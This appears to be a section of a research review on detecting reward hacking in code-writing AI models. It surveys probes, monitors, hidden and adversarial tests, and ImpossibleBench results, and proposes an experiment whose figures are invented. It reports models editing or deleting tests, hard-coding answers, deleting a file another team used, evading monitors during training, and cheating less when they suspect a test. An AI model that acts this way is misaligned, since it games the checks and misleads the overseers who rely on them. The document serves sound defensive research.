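Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested reward hack detection on 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contained a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, which averaged 26 messages, and three software engineers reviewed them. The hacks covered 54 types, including editing tests and extending a time limit instead of speeding up slow code.

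The monitors judged some sessions alone and others in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best of them, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% in groups. The paper calls this score a detection rate, but it is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and benign sessions, so GPT-5.2 didn't necessarily catch 63% of the hacks. On the benchmark's full mix of sessions, tossing a coin would score about 50%.

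When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it flagged no benign sessions but missed most of the hacks. Its score was 34 percentage points higher when it judged sessions in groups of ten. Comparison probably helps because a shortcut looks stranger next to normal work. For example, a lookup table would stand out beside three programs that calculate leap years. The monitors also identified the type of hack more accurately when 90% of the sessions in a group were benign than when 25% were. Comparison may therefore become less useful once training has made hacks common.

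Monitors often cleared a hacked session because the user had accepted the result, or because the coding agent had been open about what it did. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. They were fairly good at identifying edited tests, but much worse at identifying hacks that depended on context, such as the use of leaked information. The monitor models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

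Deshpande and colleagues found that every monitor they compared wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of benign sessions. Each monitor's false-alarm rate was therefore at least 3.5%, though it might be lower on ordinary code because the benign sessions were deliberately hard to recognise as benign.

### Probing the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations a model computes as it writes. The developer collects the model's attempts at tasks, labels each one as a shortcut or an honest attempt, and fits the probe to tell them apart. The probe outputs a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Unlike a language model, a probe provides no explanation for its score.

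The labels determine what the probe learns to detect. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails. The hack succeeds only if the program passes the remaining tests. A developer who labels only successful hacks as shortcuts would teach the probe to treat a failed attempt as honest.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, measured how much this matters. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competitive programming problems, using prompts that permitted shortcuts. In some attempts the model could edit the visible tests, and in others only its solution. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts using the final files and the test results, and a rule labelled the rest. A human auditor agreed with 97.0% of a sample of 305 labels.

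The main HackTrace probe takes activations from two of the model's 36 layers at every token. It combines them in a weighted sum to score each token, then averages the eight highest scores, so a few suspicious lines can raise an alarm even in a long program. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds only about 3 milliseconds per attempt.

The researchers trained one version of the probe on attempted shortcuts and another on successful ones. They measured how often each version gave a shortcut attempt a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem, where 50% is chance. When the model could edit the tests, the version trained on attempts ranked the pair correctly 98.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the version trained on successes. Two other designs fell to 30.3% and 13.3% when trained on successes, so they usually gave the honest attempt the higher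 score.

The training data contained few successful hacks of this kind, which could have explained the difference. But the gap remained (94.1% against 43.5%) when Jiang, Li and colleagues gave a related probe equal numbers of each. The choice of label mattered less when the model couldn't edit the tests.

They also compared several monitors, setting each one's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of honest attempts. The table shows the share of shortcuts each monitor caught.

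| Monitor | All attempts | Tests editable | Tests read-only, program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B prompted to read the files | 68.4% | 6.2% | 99.2% |
| Simple features of the files | 74.6% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| Activation probe | 92.0% | 70.9% | 100% |
| HackTrace's combination of probes and file features | 99.3% | 98.2% | 100% |

The prompted model easily recognised hard-coded answers but missed nearly all the tampering with tests. Simple file features detected tampering well, but this result may overstate how well they work because the model that labelled the data was given some of the same features. Combining the two worked best because each caught shortcuts that the other missed.

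The probe's ranking accuracy fell to 63.4% on an unfamiliar set of programming tasks with a planted loophole. Another HackTrace probe, which had done slightly worse in the original tests, reached 91.7%. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe that works well in one environment will work in another. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

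### How early a model can earn the reward

A shortcut usually takes less work than solving the problem. Wang and colleagues use this in a test called TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. (Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark is also called TRACE, but the two are unrelated.) The test needs no labelled hacks and no second model to interpret the reasoning. It works like this:

1. Take a finished chain of thought and cut it at several points, such as after 20%, 40% and 60% of the text.
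2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Score the forced answer with the same reward used in training, including any flaws. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and averaged their rewards. For code, they usually took one program and used the share of tests it passed.
4. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning the model had seen. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
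5. Compare the score with the model's average before reinforcement learning. A higher score counts as a sign of hacking.

Here are invented results for three rollouts that all end with a rewarded answer, using a simple average instead of the area under the curve.

| Rollout | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, solved honestly | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
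| Hard problem, leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Easy problem, solved honestly | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The model with the leaked answer can give it almost immediately, however long and sensible its reasoning looks. The honest model needs most of its reasoning to answer the hard problem but almost none to answer the easy one, so on the easy problem its score is close to that of the model with the leaked answer.

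In one test on mathematics, the TRACE method reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor that read the reasoning. In the equivalent coding test, where the prompt contained a solution, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. TRACE still had F1 scores above 0.8 when only part of the mathematics training data contained a loophole.

Wang and colleagues also used the scores to look for an unknown loophole. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the loophole, which was the leaked problem numbers, but couldn't find it when they sorted the responses by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead.

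The researchers planted simple loopholes that gave away the answer or accepted an obviously wrong one, so the method may do worse on real hacks. If a shortcut took several steps to build, the reward would rise later. The method also can't distinguish the divisible-by-four rule from the full leap-year rule if the model can write both without reasoning. As models become able to solve harder problems without writing anything first, more of the honest solutions will look like the easy problem in the table.

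Self-reflection can cause false alarms too. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the way through its reasoning and spends the rest rechecking it, its TRACE score will be at least about 0.4, even if it needed every earlier step. Training that increases the kind of rechecking Kang and colleagues observed could therefore raise TRACE scores without increasing hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on problems without loopholes and adjusting the threshold, but they didn't test the adjustment.

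### Using a monitor during training

A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor detects a hack. Jiang, Li and colleagues did this with the HackTrace probes, using the reward:

*R* − *λψ*

*R* is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, *ψ* is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A shortcut that passes and gets a monitor score of 1 earns 1 − *λ*, while an honest failure with a monitor score of 0 earns 0. If *λ* is 0.5, the detected shortcut earns 0.5, which is still more than the honest failure earns. If *λ* is 2, the shortcut earns −1, which is less.

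The results matched this arithmetic. With *λ* at 0.5, shortcuts made up 81.3% of passing programs on new problems, compared with 81.6% without a penalty. In a similar experiment with *λ* at 10, the main probe reduced the share from 85.1% to 1.5%, and honest passes rose from 8.3% to 30.8% of all attempts. Only 18.8% of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, so about four in ten honest passes were still wrong. A monitor that looks for shortcuts isn't meant to catch those errors.

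Penalised models can also learn to evade the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied when this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the model replace the official tests with its own. No prompt encouraged the hack, and hacking earned no more reward than a correct solution. They repeated each setup with ten seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the experiments tested monitors of outputs and activations but not of reasoning.

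The researchers tried a probe trained on other examples of deception and a judge based on Qwen3 235B, a much larger model. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. They then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

A real monitor tends to make the same mistakes on similar programs, so training can reinforce whatever kind of hack it misses. Random mistakes have no such pattern for the model to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work once the model starts to adapt to it.

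Wong and colleagues explain the success of the simulated 90% monitor with a calculation. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty was also 3. The monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts. If the model can solve 35% of the problems, the average rewards are:

- **Hacking:** 3.5 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8
- **Trying to solve the problem:** 0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25

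Trying pays more. In general, if the monitor's accuracy is *a* and the model can solve a share *s* of the problems, trying pays more when:

*a* > 1 − *s*/2

The monitor has to be more than 90% accurate when the solve rate is 20%, but only about 76% accurate when it is 49%. The formula assumes that mistakes are random and that every attempted hack works, but it shows why the monitor can be less accurate when problems are easier.

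In the experiments, easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs learned to hack on the hardest dataset, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, compared with six of ten on the easiest, where it initially solved 49%. With so few runs, some of that difference could be luck, but hacking also started about 70 steps later on average on the easiest dataset. Under GRPO, a hack gets a smaller advantage when other attempts in its group have solved the problem honestly. Doubling training on the easiest dataset changed the results little, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay hacking.

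Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy as the model adapted. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

Replacing a judge after the model has learned to evade it may not help much. In three runs where the accuracy of the training judge, Qwen3 235B, fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, apparently because they shared some of its weaknesses.

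Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more but also increased the model's incentive to evade the monitor. In the harshest setup, four in ten runs collapsed, with the model producing almost only wrong answers. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them stopped the model from learning to shift its activations away from what the probe detected, but hacks the probe had missed from the start could still become more common.

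Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks, using easier problems, more sensitive thresholds and either a stronger judge or a probe that discarded flagged attempts. In medical conversations, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, each monitor reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biographies, where the hack was to invent details, the stronger judge eliminated hacking, but the probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points.

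The HackTrace probes held up better as a penalty, probably because the researchers had trained them on the same kinds of tasks and shortcuts. Wong and colleagues trained their main coding probe on other kinds of deception, and it caught only 51% of the coding hacks before the model's training began. A probe they trained on their own coding environment also suppressed hacking. But with new seeds, the model's activations still shifted away from what that probe detected, so it might have failed in a longer run.

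A developer can also keep one monitor out of the training reward and use it only for checking. This works best if it uses different evidence from the monitors used in the reward. In one HackTrace experiment, the model learned to evade a penalty based on word patterns in the code, and shortcuts rose again to 46% of passing programs during training. A HackTrace probe that had not contributed to the penalty still flagged 96% of those shortcuts. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) similarly reports that probes on the activations still caught a high share of hacks by models that had learned to fool a monitor reading their reasoning.

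### How often an alarm is right

A monitor can look accurate in tests and still raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a model produces 10,000 rollouts and 1% of them are hacks. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts would flag 90 hacks and 495 honest rollouts.

| | Rollouts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
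| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. The monitor makes few mistakes per honest rollout, but there are 99 times as many honest rollouts as hacks. For a hack rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is:

*ps* ÷ [ *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* ]

With the same monitor, the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks rises to 67% when 10% of rollouts are hacks and to 95% when half are. The g-mean² score doesn't show this difference, because it stays at 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 at any hack rate.

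The HackTrace data include a realistic test with few hacks. When Jiang, Li and colleagues removed the wording that permitted shortcuts and kept the tests read-only, the shortcut rate fell to 0.9% (37 of 4,000 attempts). At its existing threshold, the main probe caught 27 of the 37 and wrongly flagged about four honest attempts (0.1%), so nearly nine in ten alarms were correct. This share is much higher than in the worked example because the false-alarm rate was so low, but 37 shortcuts are too few for a precise estimate.

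That false-alarm rate didn't hold in every setting. When the model could edit the tests and the prompt no longer invited it to use any means necessary, the same threshold flagged 3.0% of honest attempts and caught 82% of shortcuts. Shortcuts made up 19.5% of attempts there, so most alarms would still have been correct. If they had made up only 1%, about 22% of the alarms would have been correct.

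The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. During training, a developer may accept many false alarms to remove the incentive to hack. In the medical task, the improved probe used a threshold that caught 75% of hacks in a test before training but also flagged 48% of honest responses. The same threshold would be unsuitable for choosing responses for human review, because reviewers would have to read nearly half of the honest ones.

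A second monitor can reduce false alarms. If another monitor with the same accuracy checked the 585 flagged rollouts, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag 81 hacks and about 25 honest rollouts. The share of correct alarms would rise from 15% to about 77%. The improvement would be smaller if the two monitors made similar mistakes, so adding a probe to a code monitor may help more than adding another language model that reads the same code.

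### Turning activations into text

Reviewers need to know what caused each alarm, but a probe's score doesn't explain this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to turn activations into readable text.

The method uses two copies of the model. One learns to write a description of an activation, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse. No one has to supply labelled examples of good descriptions or decide in advance which behaviour to look for.

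A close reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true, because training rewards the match between activations and doesn't directly reward clear or faithful text. In the researchers' tests, the descriptions became more informative over training, but a plausible false detail could remain if it did little harm to the reconstruction. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

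In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic is putting more effort into monitoring activations. The team is concerned that reading outputs and written reasoning will become less effective as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. The team has also put significant effort into investigating misaligned behaviour after it happens, which often requires working out what drove a model's decision.

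## Validation tests and an experiment that varies reflection and reward

Besides monitoring a model for evidence that it took a shortcut, a developer can run the finished program on new inputs to check whether it works. This requires no access to the model's reasoning or activations. The hard part is choosing inputs that would expose a shortcut and working out the right output for each one.

### Hidden tests

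The simplest check is to hide some of the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. The agents could read, edit and run the remaining tests, and didn't know that hidden ones existed.

Nine problems had tests that contained errors or rejected some valid answers. On the other 145, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers in 2.1% of its programs and wrote what the researchers call heuristic solutions in 20.7%. A heuristic solution might, for example, solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for every large one. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on only 0.7% of problems and wrote heuristic solutions at the same rate.

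In the main comparison, the three agents wrote a total of 14 programs across all the problems that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Ten were shortcuts. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test.

Six of Claude Code's heuristic programs on the 145 problems passed the visible tests, and three of those six also passed the hidden tests. A random sample of a test set tends to have the same gaps as the rest of it. For example, if none of the original leap-year tests covers a century year, holding some of them back won't expose the divisible-by-four rule.

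Hidden tests also provide little information about failed attempts to cheat. Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded programs on these problems didn't pass the visible tests, so a study of only the passing programs would have missed them. Gabor and colleagues had better results when GPT-5 read the problem and the finished code. On the 145 problems, it raised one false alarm and missed none of the known shortcuts. But the data contained only 12 confirmed cases, and no one reviewed every program that the automatic checks had cleared.

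### Generated and adversarial tests

A developer can fill gaps in a test set by generating new tests, but random inputs are often not enough. Suppose a program has to add up the distances from every point in a branching tree to its root. A naive program that retraces each path is fast on most random trees, because their branches are short. It becomes very slow if the tree is a single long chain, which a random generator will almost never produce.

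In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o look for such cases. It described several flawed solutions to each problem, worked out which inputs would make them fail, and wrote programs to generate those inputs. It also wrote some inputs directly and produced others with ordinary random generators. Human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs, and the researchers kept a set of tests only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

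The new tests were much stricter on hard problems. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted the hardest group, 55.9% of the programs that passed the new tests were correct, compared with 17.8% of those that passed TACO, an older test set. More than four in ten programs that passed the new tests were still wrong. For programs written by people, the new tests accepted more of the correct ones than TACO did, but a slightly smaller share of the programs they accepted were correct (79.1%, compared with 81.5%).

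Stricter tests may also make training more effective. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with each test set. Its accuracy on 105 new problems fell from 38.5% to 37.0% with TACO and rose to 39.4% with the new tests. The gap between the trained models is fewer than three problems, so it could easily be chance. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts differed more, at 57.1% with TACO and 64.8% with the new tests.

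HardTestGen writes its tests without seeing the program they will check. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to expose the fault in a particular program. The model writes one input and the output it expects, and earns a reward if that output is right and the program fails the test. Once the model can expose a fault, a second model looks for another wrong program that passes the same test, so the training gets harder.

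The best version exposed the fault 37.0% of the time, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4-turbo, but only 21.1% of the time on the hardest third of the programs. About a quarter of its tests had the wrong expected output, so they would reject a correct program.

Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual, which makes their correct outputs hard to predict. When the researchers rewarded an earlier version for any input that broke the program, the share of such inputs rose from 47% to 63%, but the share of correct expected outputs fell from 66% to 45%. The share of tests that were both correct and effective stayed at about 30%. A developer with a correct program can avoid this trade-off by using it to calculate the outputs, but there may be no such program for new software.

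### Changed inputs with known answers

A developer who has a correct reference program can also change the inputs and compare the program's results with the reference's. Rajan did this in the audit of an agent's training data, running the reference fix twice on each input and discarding any input that gave two different results, since those could depend on random numbers. Of the 873 patches, 530 differed from the reference on at least one remaining input, compared with the 169 that differed on an input described in the bug report.

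A reviewing model judged some of the differences harmless. In 15 of these cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

Sometimes a developer has no reference program but knows how two answers should be related. The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so a leap-year function should give the same answer for 2000 and 2400. Checking that answers 400 years apart match would catch a lookup table that covers only 2000, but it would miss the divisible-by-four rule, which gives the same wrong answer for 1900 and 2300.

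### Tests that contradict the task

The checks so far test whether a program is wrong, whereas *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sets tasks on which any passing program must be wrong. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires the wrong output. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different outputs for the same input, so a model can pass only by a trick such as editing the tests or counting calls to the function.

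The prompt told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were faulty, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. Another 103 tasks were based on LiveCodeBench.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, its cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. Giving it a way to report the problem and stop reduced its rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%.

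These results show how a model responds to a contradiction, but it may behave differently when an honest solution is possible. Some models may also have treated the test as right and the instructions as out of date. The benchmark can't detect a narrow rule that a model writes in good faith for an ordinary task, and it doesn't count failed attempts to cheat.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped the models from editing the tests, but the models could still write code that recognised particular tests.

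### Current scores

Newer models cheat less on some of these evaluations. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, some of which don't involve passing tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using.

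Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The newer Gemini 4 Neon had a cheating rate of 8.0%. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

A low score may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and tentative, and it used a single environment. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its cheating rate on planted shortcuts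 will be lower than its rate in ordinary use.

The choice of tasks matters too. On the benchmark that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave both the same score.

### A proposed experiment

These tests can show that a program is wrong or that a model cheated, but not whether extra reflection makes the cheating harder to see. One clue comes from ImpossibleBench, where allowing several submissions with feedback raised the models' average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and their average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. However, the models were responding to test results, not just rereading their work, and the comparison didn't measure how easy the cheating was to detect.

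An experiment could vary reflection and test quality together. The design below is a proposal assembled from existing methods, and its results are invented.

Researchers would train four versions of one open reasoning model on the same programming problems. Two would write a program, then review and revise it once. The other two would review and revise theirs three times. In each pair, one version would train on sound tests and the other on weak ones.

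Only the final program would earn a reward, 1 for passing every training test and 0 otherwise, and GRPO would credit that reward to every round. There would be no bonus for improvement, so the model would gain no extra reward by deliberately making a mistake in the first round.

HardTestGen could supply both sets of tests, with its full set as the sound tests and the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly as the weak ones. He and colleagues tried both sets on programs from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 92% of the correct programs passed each set, but 79% of the programs that passed the full set were correct, compared with 42% for the weak set. The weak set is closer to ordinary weak testing than the coding reward used by Yan and Hewitt, which rejected correct programs.

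The researchers would measure four things, including the hack rate. To find it, they would run every version's programs on the weak tests and on a separate set of hidden tests, such as the official tests released by the competition site AtCoder. A program that passed the weak tests but failed the hidden ones would be a possible hack. Reviewers who didn't know which version had written the program would then separate shortcuts from bugs and slow code. The distinction matters because 30% of the wrong programs that language models wrote for He and colleagues failed by exceeding the time limit.

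The g-mean² score would measure how well a monitor identifies hacks by reading the reasoning. Training can change this score as well as the hack rate. Khursheed and colleagues studied character-trained models, and on some tasks monitors caught a smaller share of these models' hacks than of the original model's.

The third measure is the share of steps that are decorative according to the True Thinking Score. Because the score needs a short answer, the researchers would give the model one test input and track its confidence in the output after each step. This would show whether a step affected the model's prediction of what the program should do, but its effect on the code itself might differ.

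Finally, programmers would look for a fault, such as a reversed comparison, that the researchers had planted in a correct solution. Each programmer would see the reasoning and the code, have up to 15 minutes, and read no problem twice. The researchers would use the same kinds of fault for all four versions to make the search times easier to compare. They would also report how many people never found the fault, since an average of the successful searches would leave them out.

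### Keeping the comparison fair

All four versions should write about the same number of tokens, because three reviews would normally produce more text than one, and longer reasoning can help a monitor whatever it contains. The one-review versions could use the extra tokens for their first solution. Equal token limits wouldn't guarantee equal lengths, so the researchers would have to check the token counts in a pilot and adjust the limits.

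The versions should also be about equally accurate, because a more accurate version makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot. The researchers could save each version at several points in training and compare the saved copies that score similarly on a further set of hidden tests. But weak tests may themselves reduce accuracy, and matching would then hide part of their effect, so the researchers should also report the results for the fully trained versions.

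The experiment should use the same monitor, prompt and threshold for every version. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, changing the monitor moved the average scores by about 0.1, which could be as large as the effect of reflection.

The reward should not depend on anything the model writes in its reasoning or reviews, a rule Khursheed and colleagues followed in their character training. If it did, the model could learn to write reviews that look careful, and the versions with three reviews would have more opportunity to do so. Rewarding only the program can still influence the reasoning indirectly, but that influence would apply to all four versions.

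### The interaction contrast

Suppose the monitor detects these shares of the hacks:

| Training tests | One review | Three reviews | Effect of extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| Weak | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

The interaction contrast is the effect of extra reflection under weak tests minus its effect under sound tests:

(20 − 30) − (28 − 30) = −8 percentage points

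In this example, extra reflection reduces detection by 8 points more when the tests are weak. The same subtraction works for g-mean², the hack rate and the other measures.

Reflection could do harm even if the contrast were zero. For example, if detection fell by 10 points with both kinds of test, the contrast would be zero but the monitor would catch fewer hacks. The researchers would therefore also have to report the effect with each kind of test.

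### How many rollouts and training runs

The usual formula for the number of observations needed to compare two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is:

*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. To tell 30% detection from 20%, the calculation is:

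*n* = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

Each of the two versions would have to produce about 290 hacking rollouts. Honest rollouts don't count towards this total, because the detection rate is the share of hacks that are detected.

Estimating the interaction takes more data because it combines the uncertainty of four rates. Detecting the 8-point contrast in the table would take about 960 hacks from each version. That would require 2,400 rollouts from a version trained on weak tests if it hacked in 40% of them, and 24,000 from a version trained on sound tests if it hacked in only 4%.

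Even these numbers are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that rollouts are independent, and all the rollouts from one training run come from the same weights. If that run happens to develop unusually brief reasoning, thousands of extra rollouts will measure its brevity more precisely but won't show whether other runs would develop it too.

The coding scores that Yan and Hewitt reported varied between training seeds. For gpt-oss-20b, the intervention g-mean² averaged 0.27 over three seeds, with a spread of 0.27. Researchers have to repeat a kind of training with different seeds to learn what it usually does.

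Suppose the true detection rate averages 25% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. These are the resulting standard errors, which show how far the estimated average would typically be from the true one:

| Training runs | Hacks in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 10.3 points |
| 1 | 2,900 | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 290 | 5.6 points |

Collecting ten times as many rollouts from one run barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 290 over four runs nearly halves it. With this much variation between runs, telling 30% from 20% would take about 17 runs of each version, with 290 hacks per run. Detecting the 8-point interaction would take more than 50 runs of each version, or about eight if the standard deviation between runs were only 3 points.

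The researchers should therefore run a pilot to estimate the variation between runs before choosing the size of the experiment. Training all four versions with the same seed and data order, then repeating the set with new seeds, might remove some of the variation. The researchers would calculate one contrast for each set of four and treat it as a single observation.

### Reading the results

The researchers should decide in advance what size of effect is too small to matter, perhaps 3 points of detection. Otherwise, they might mistake an uncertain result for evidence of no effect.

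| Concern | Support | Evidence against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection makes reasoning harder to inspect | Extra reviews lower g-mean² and make planted faults slower to find, at equal length and accuracy | Both measures improve, or any change is clearly too small to matter | The monitor and the human readers disagree, or the estimates are too uncertain |
| Weak tests teach narrow heuristics | The hack rate grows more during training with weak tests, mainly on inputs those tests leave out | The hack rates stay close, even though the weak tests often rewarded wrong programs | The weak tests rarely rewarded a wrong program, or most failures are bugs and slow code |
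| The two problems make each other worse | Extra reviews reduce detection or raise the hack rate clearly more under weak tests | The contrasts are clearly too small to matter, or point the other way | The sound-test versions produce too few hacks, or the result depends on one or two seeds |

If the monitor got worse but human readers didn't, the first concern might still apply to automated monitoring. A stronger monitor would be worth trying before concluding that the reasoning itself had become less informative.

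A larger share of decorative steps wouldn't support the first concern on its own, because a step can inform a reader without affecting the answer. But it might explain why readers had slowed down. The researchers could then delete those steps and time a new group of programmers on the shorter text.
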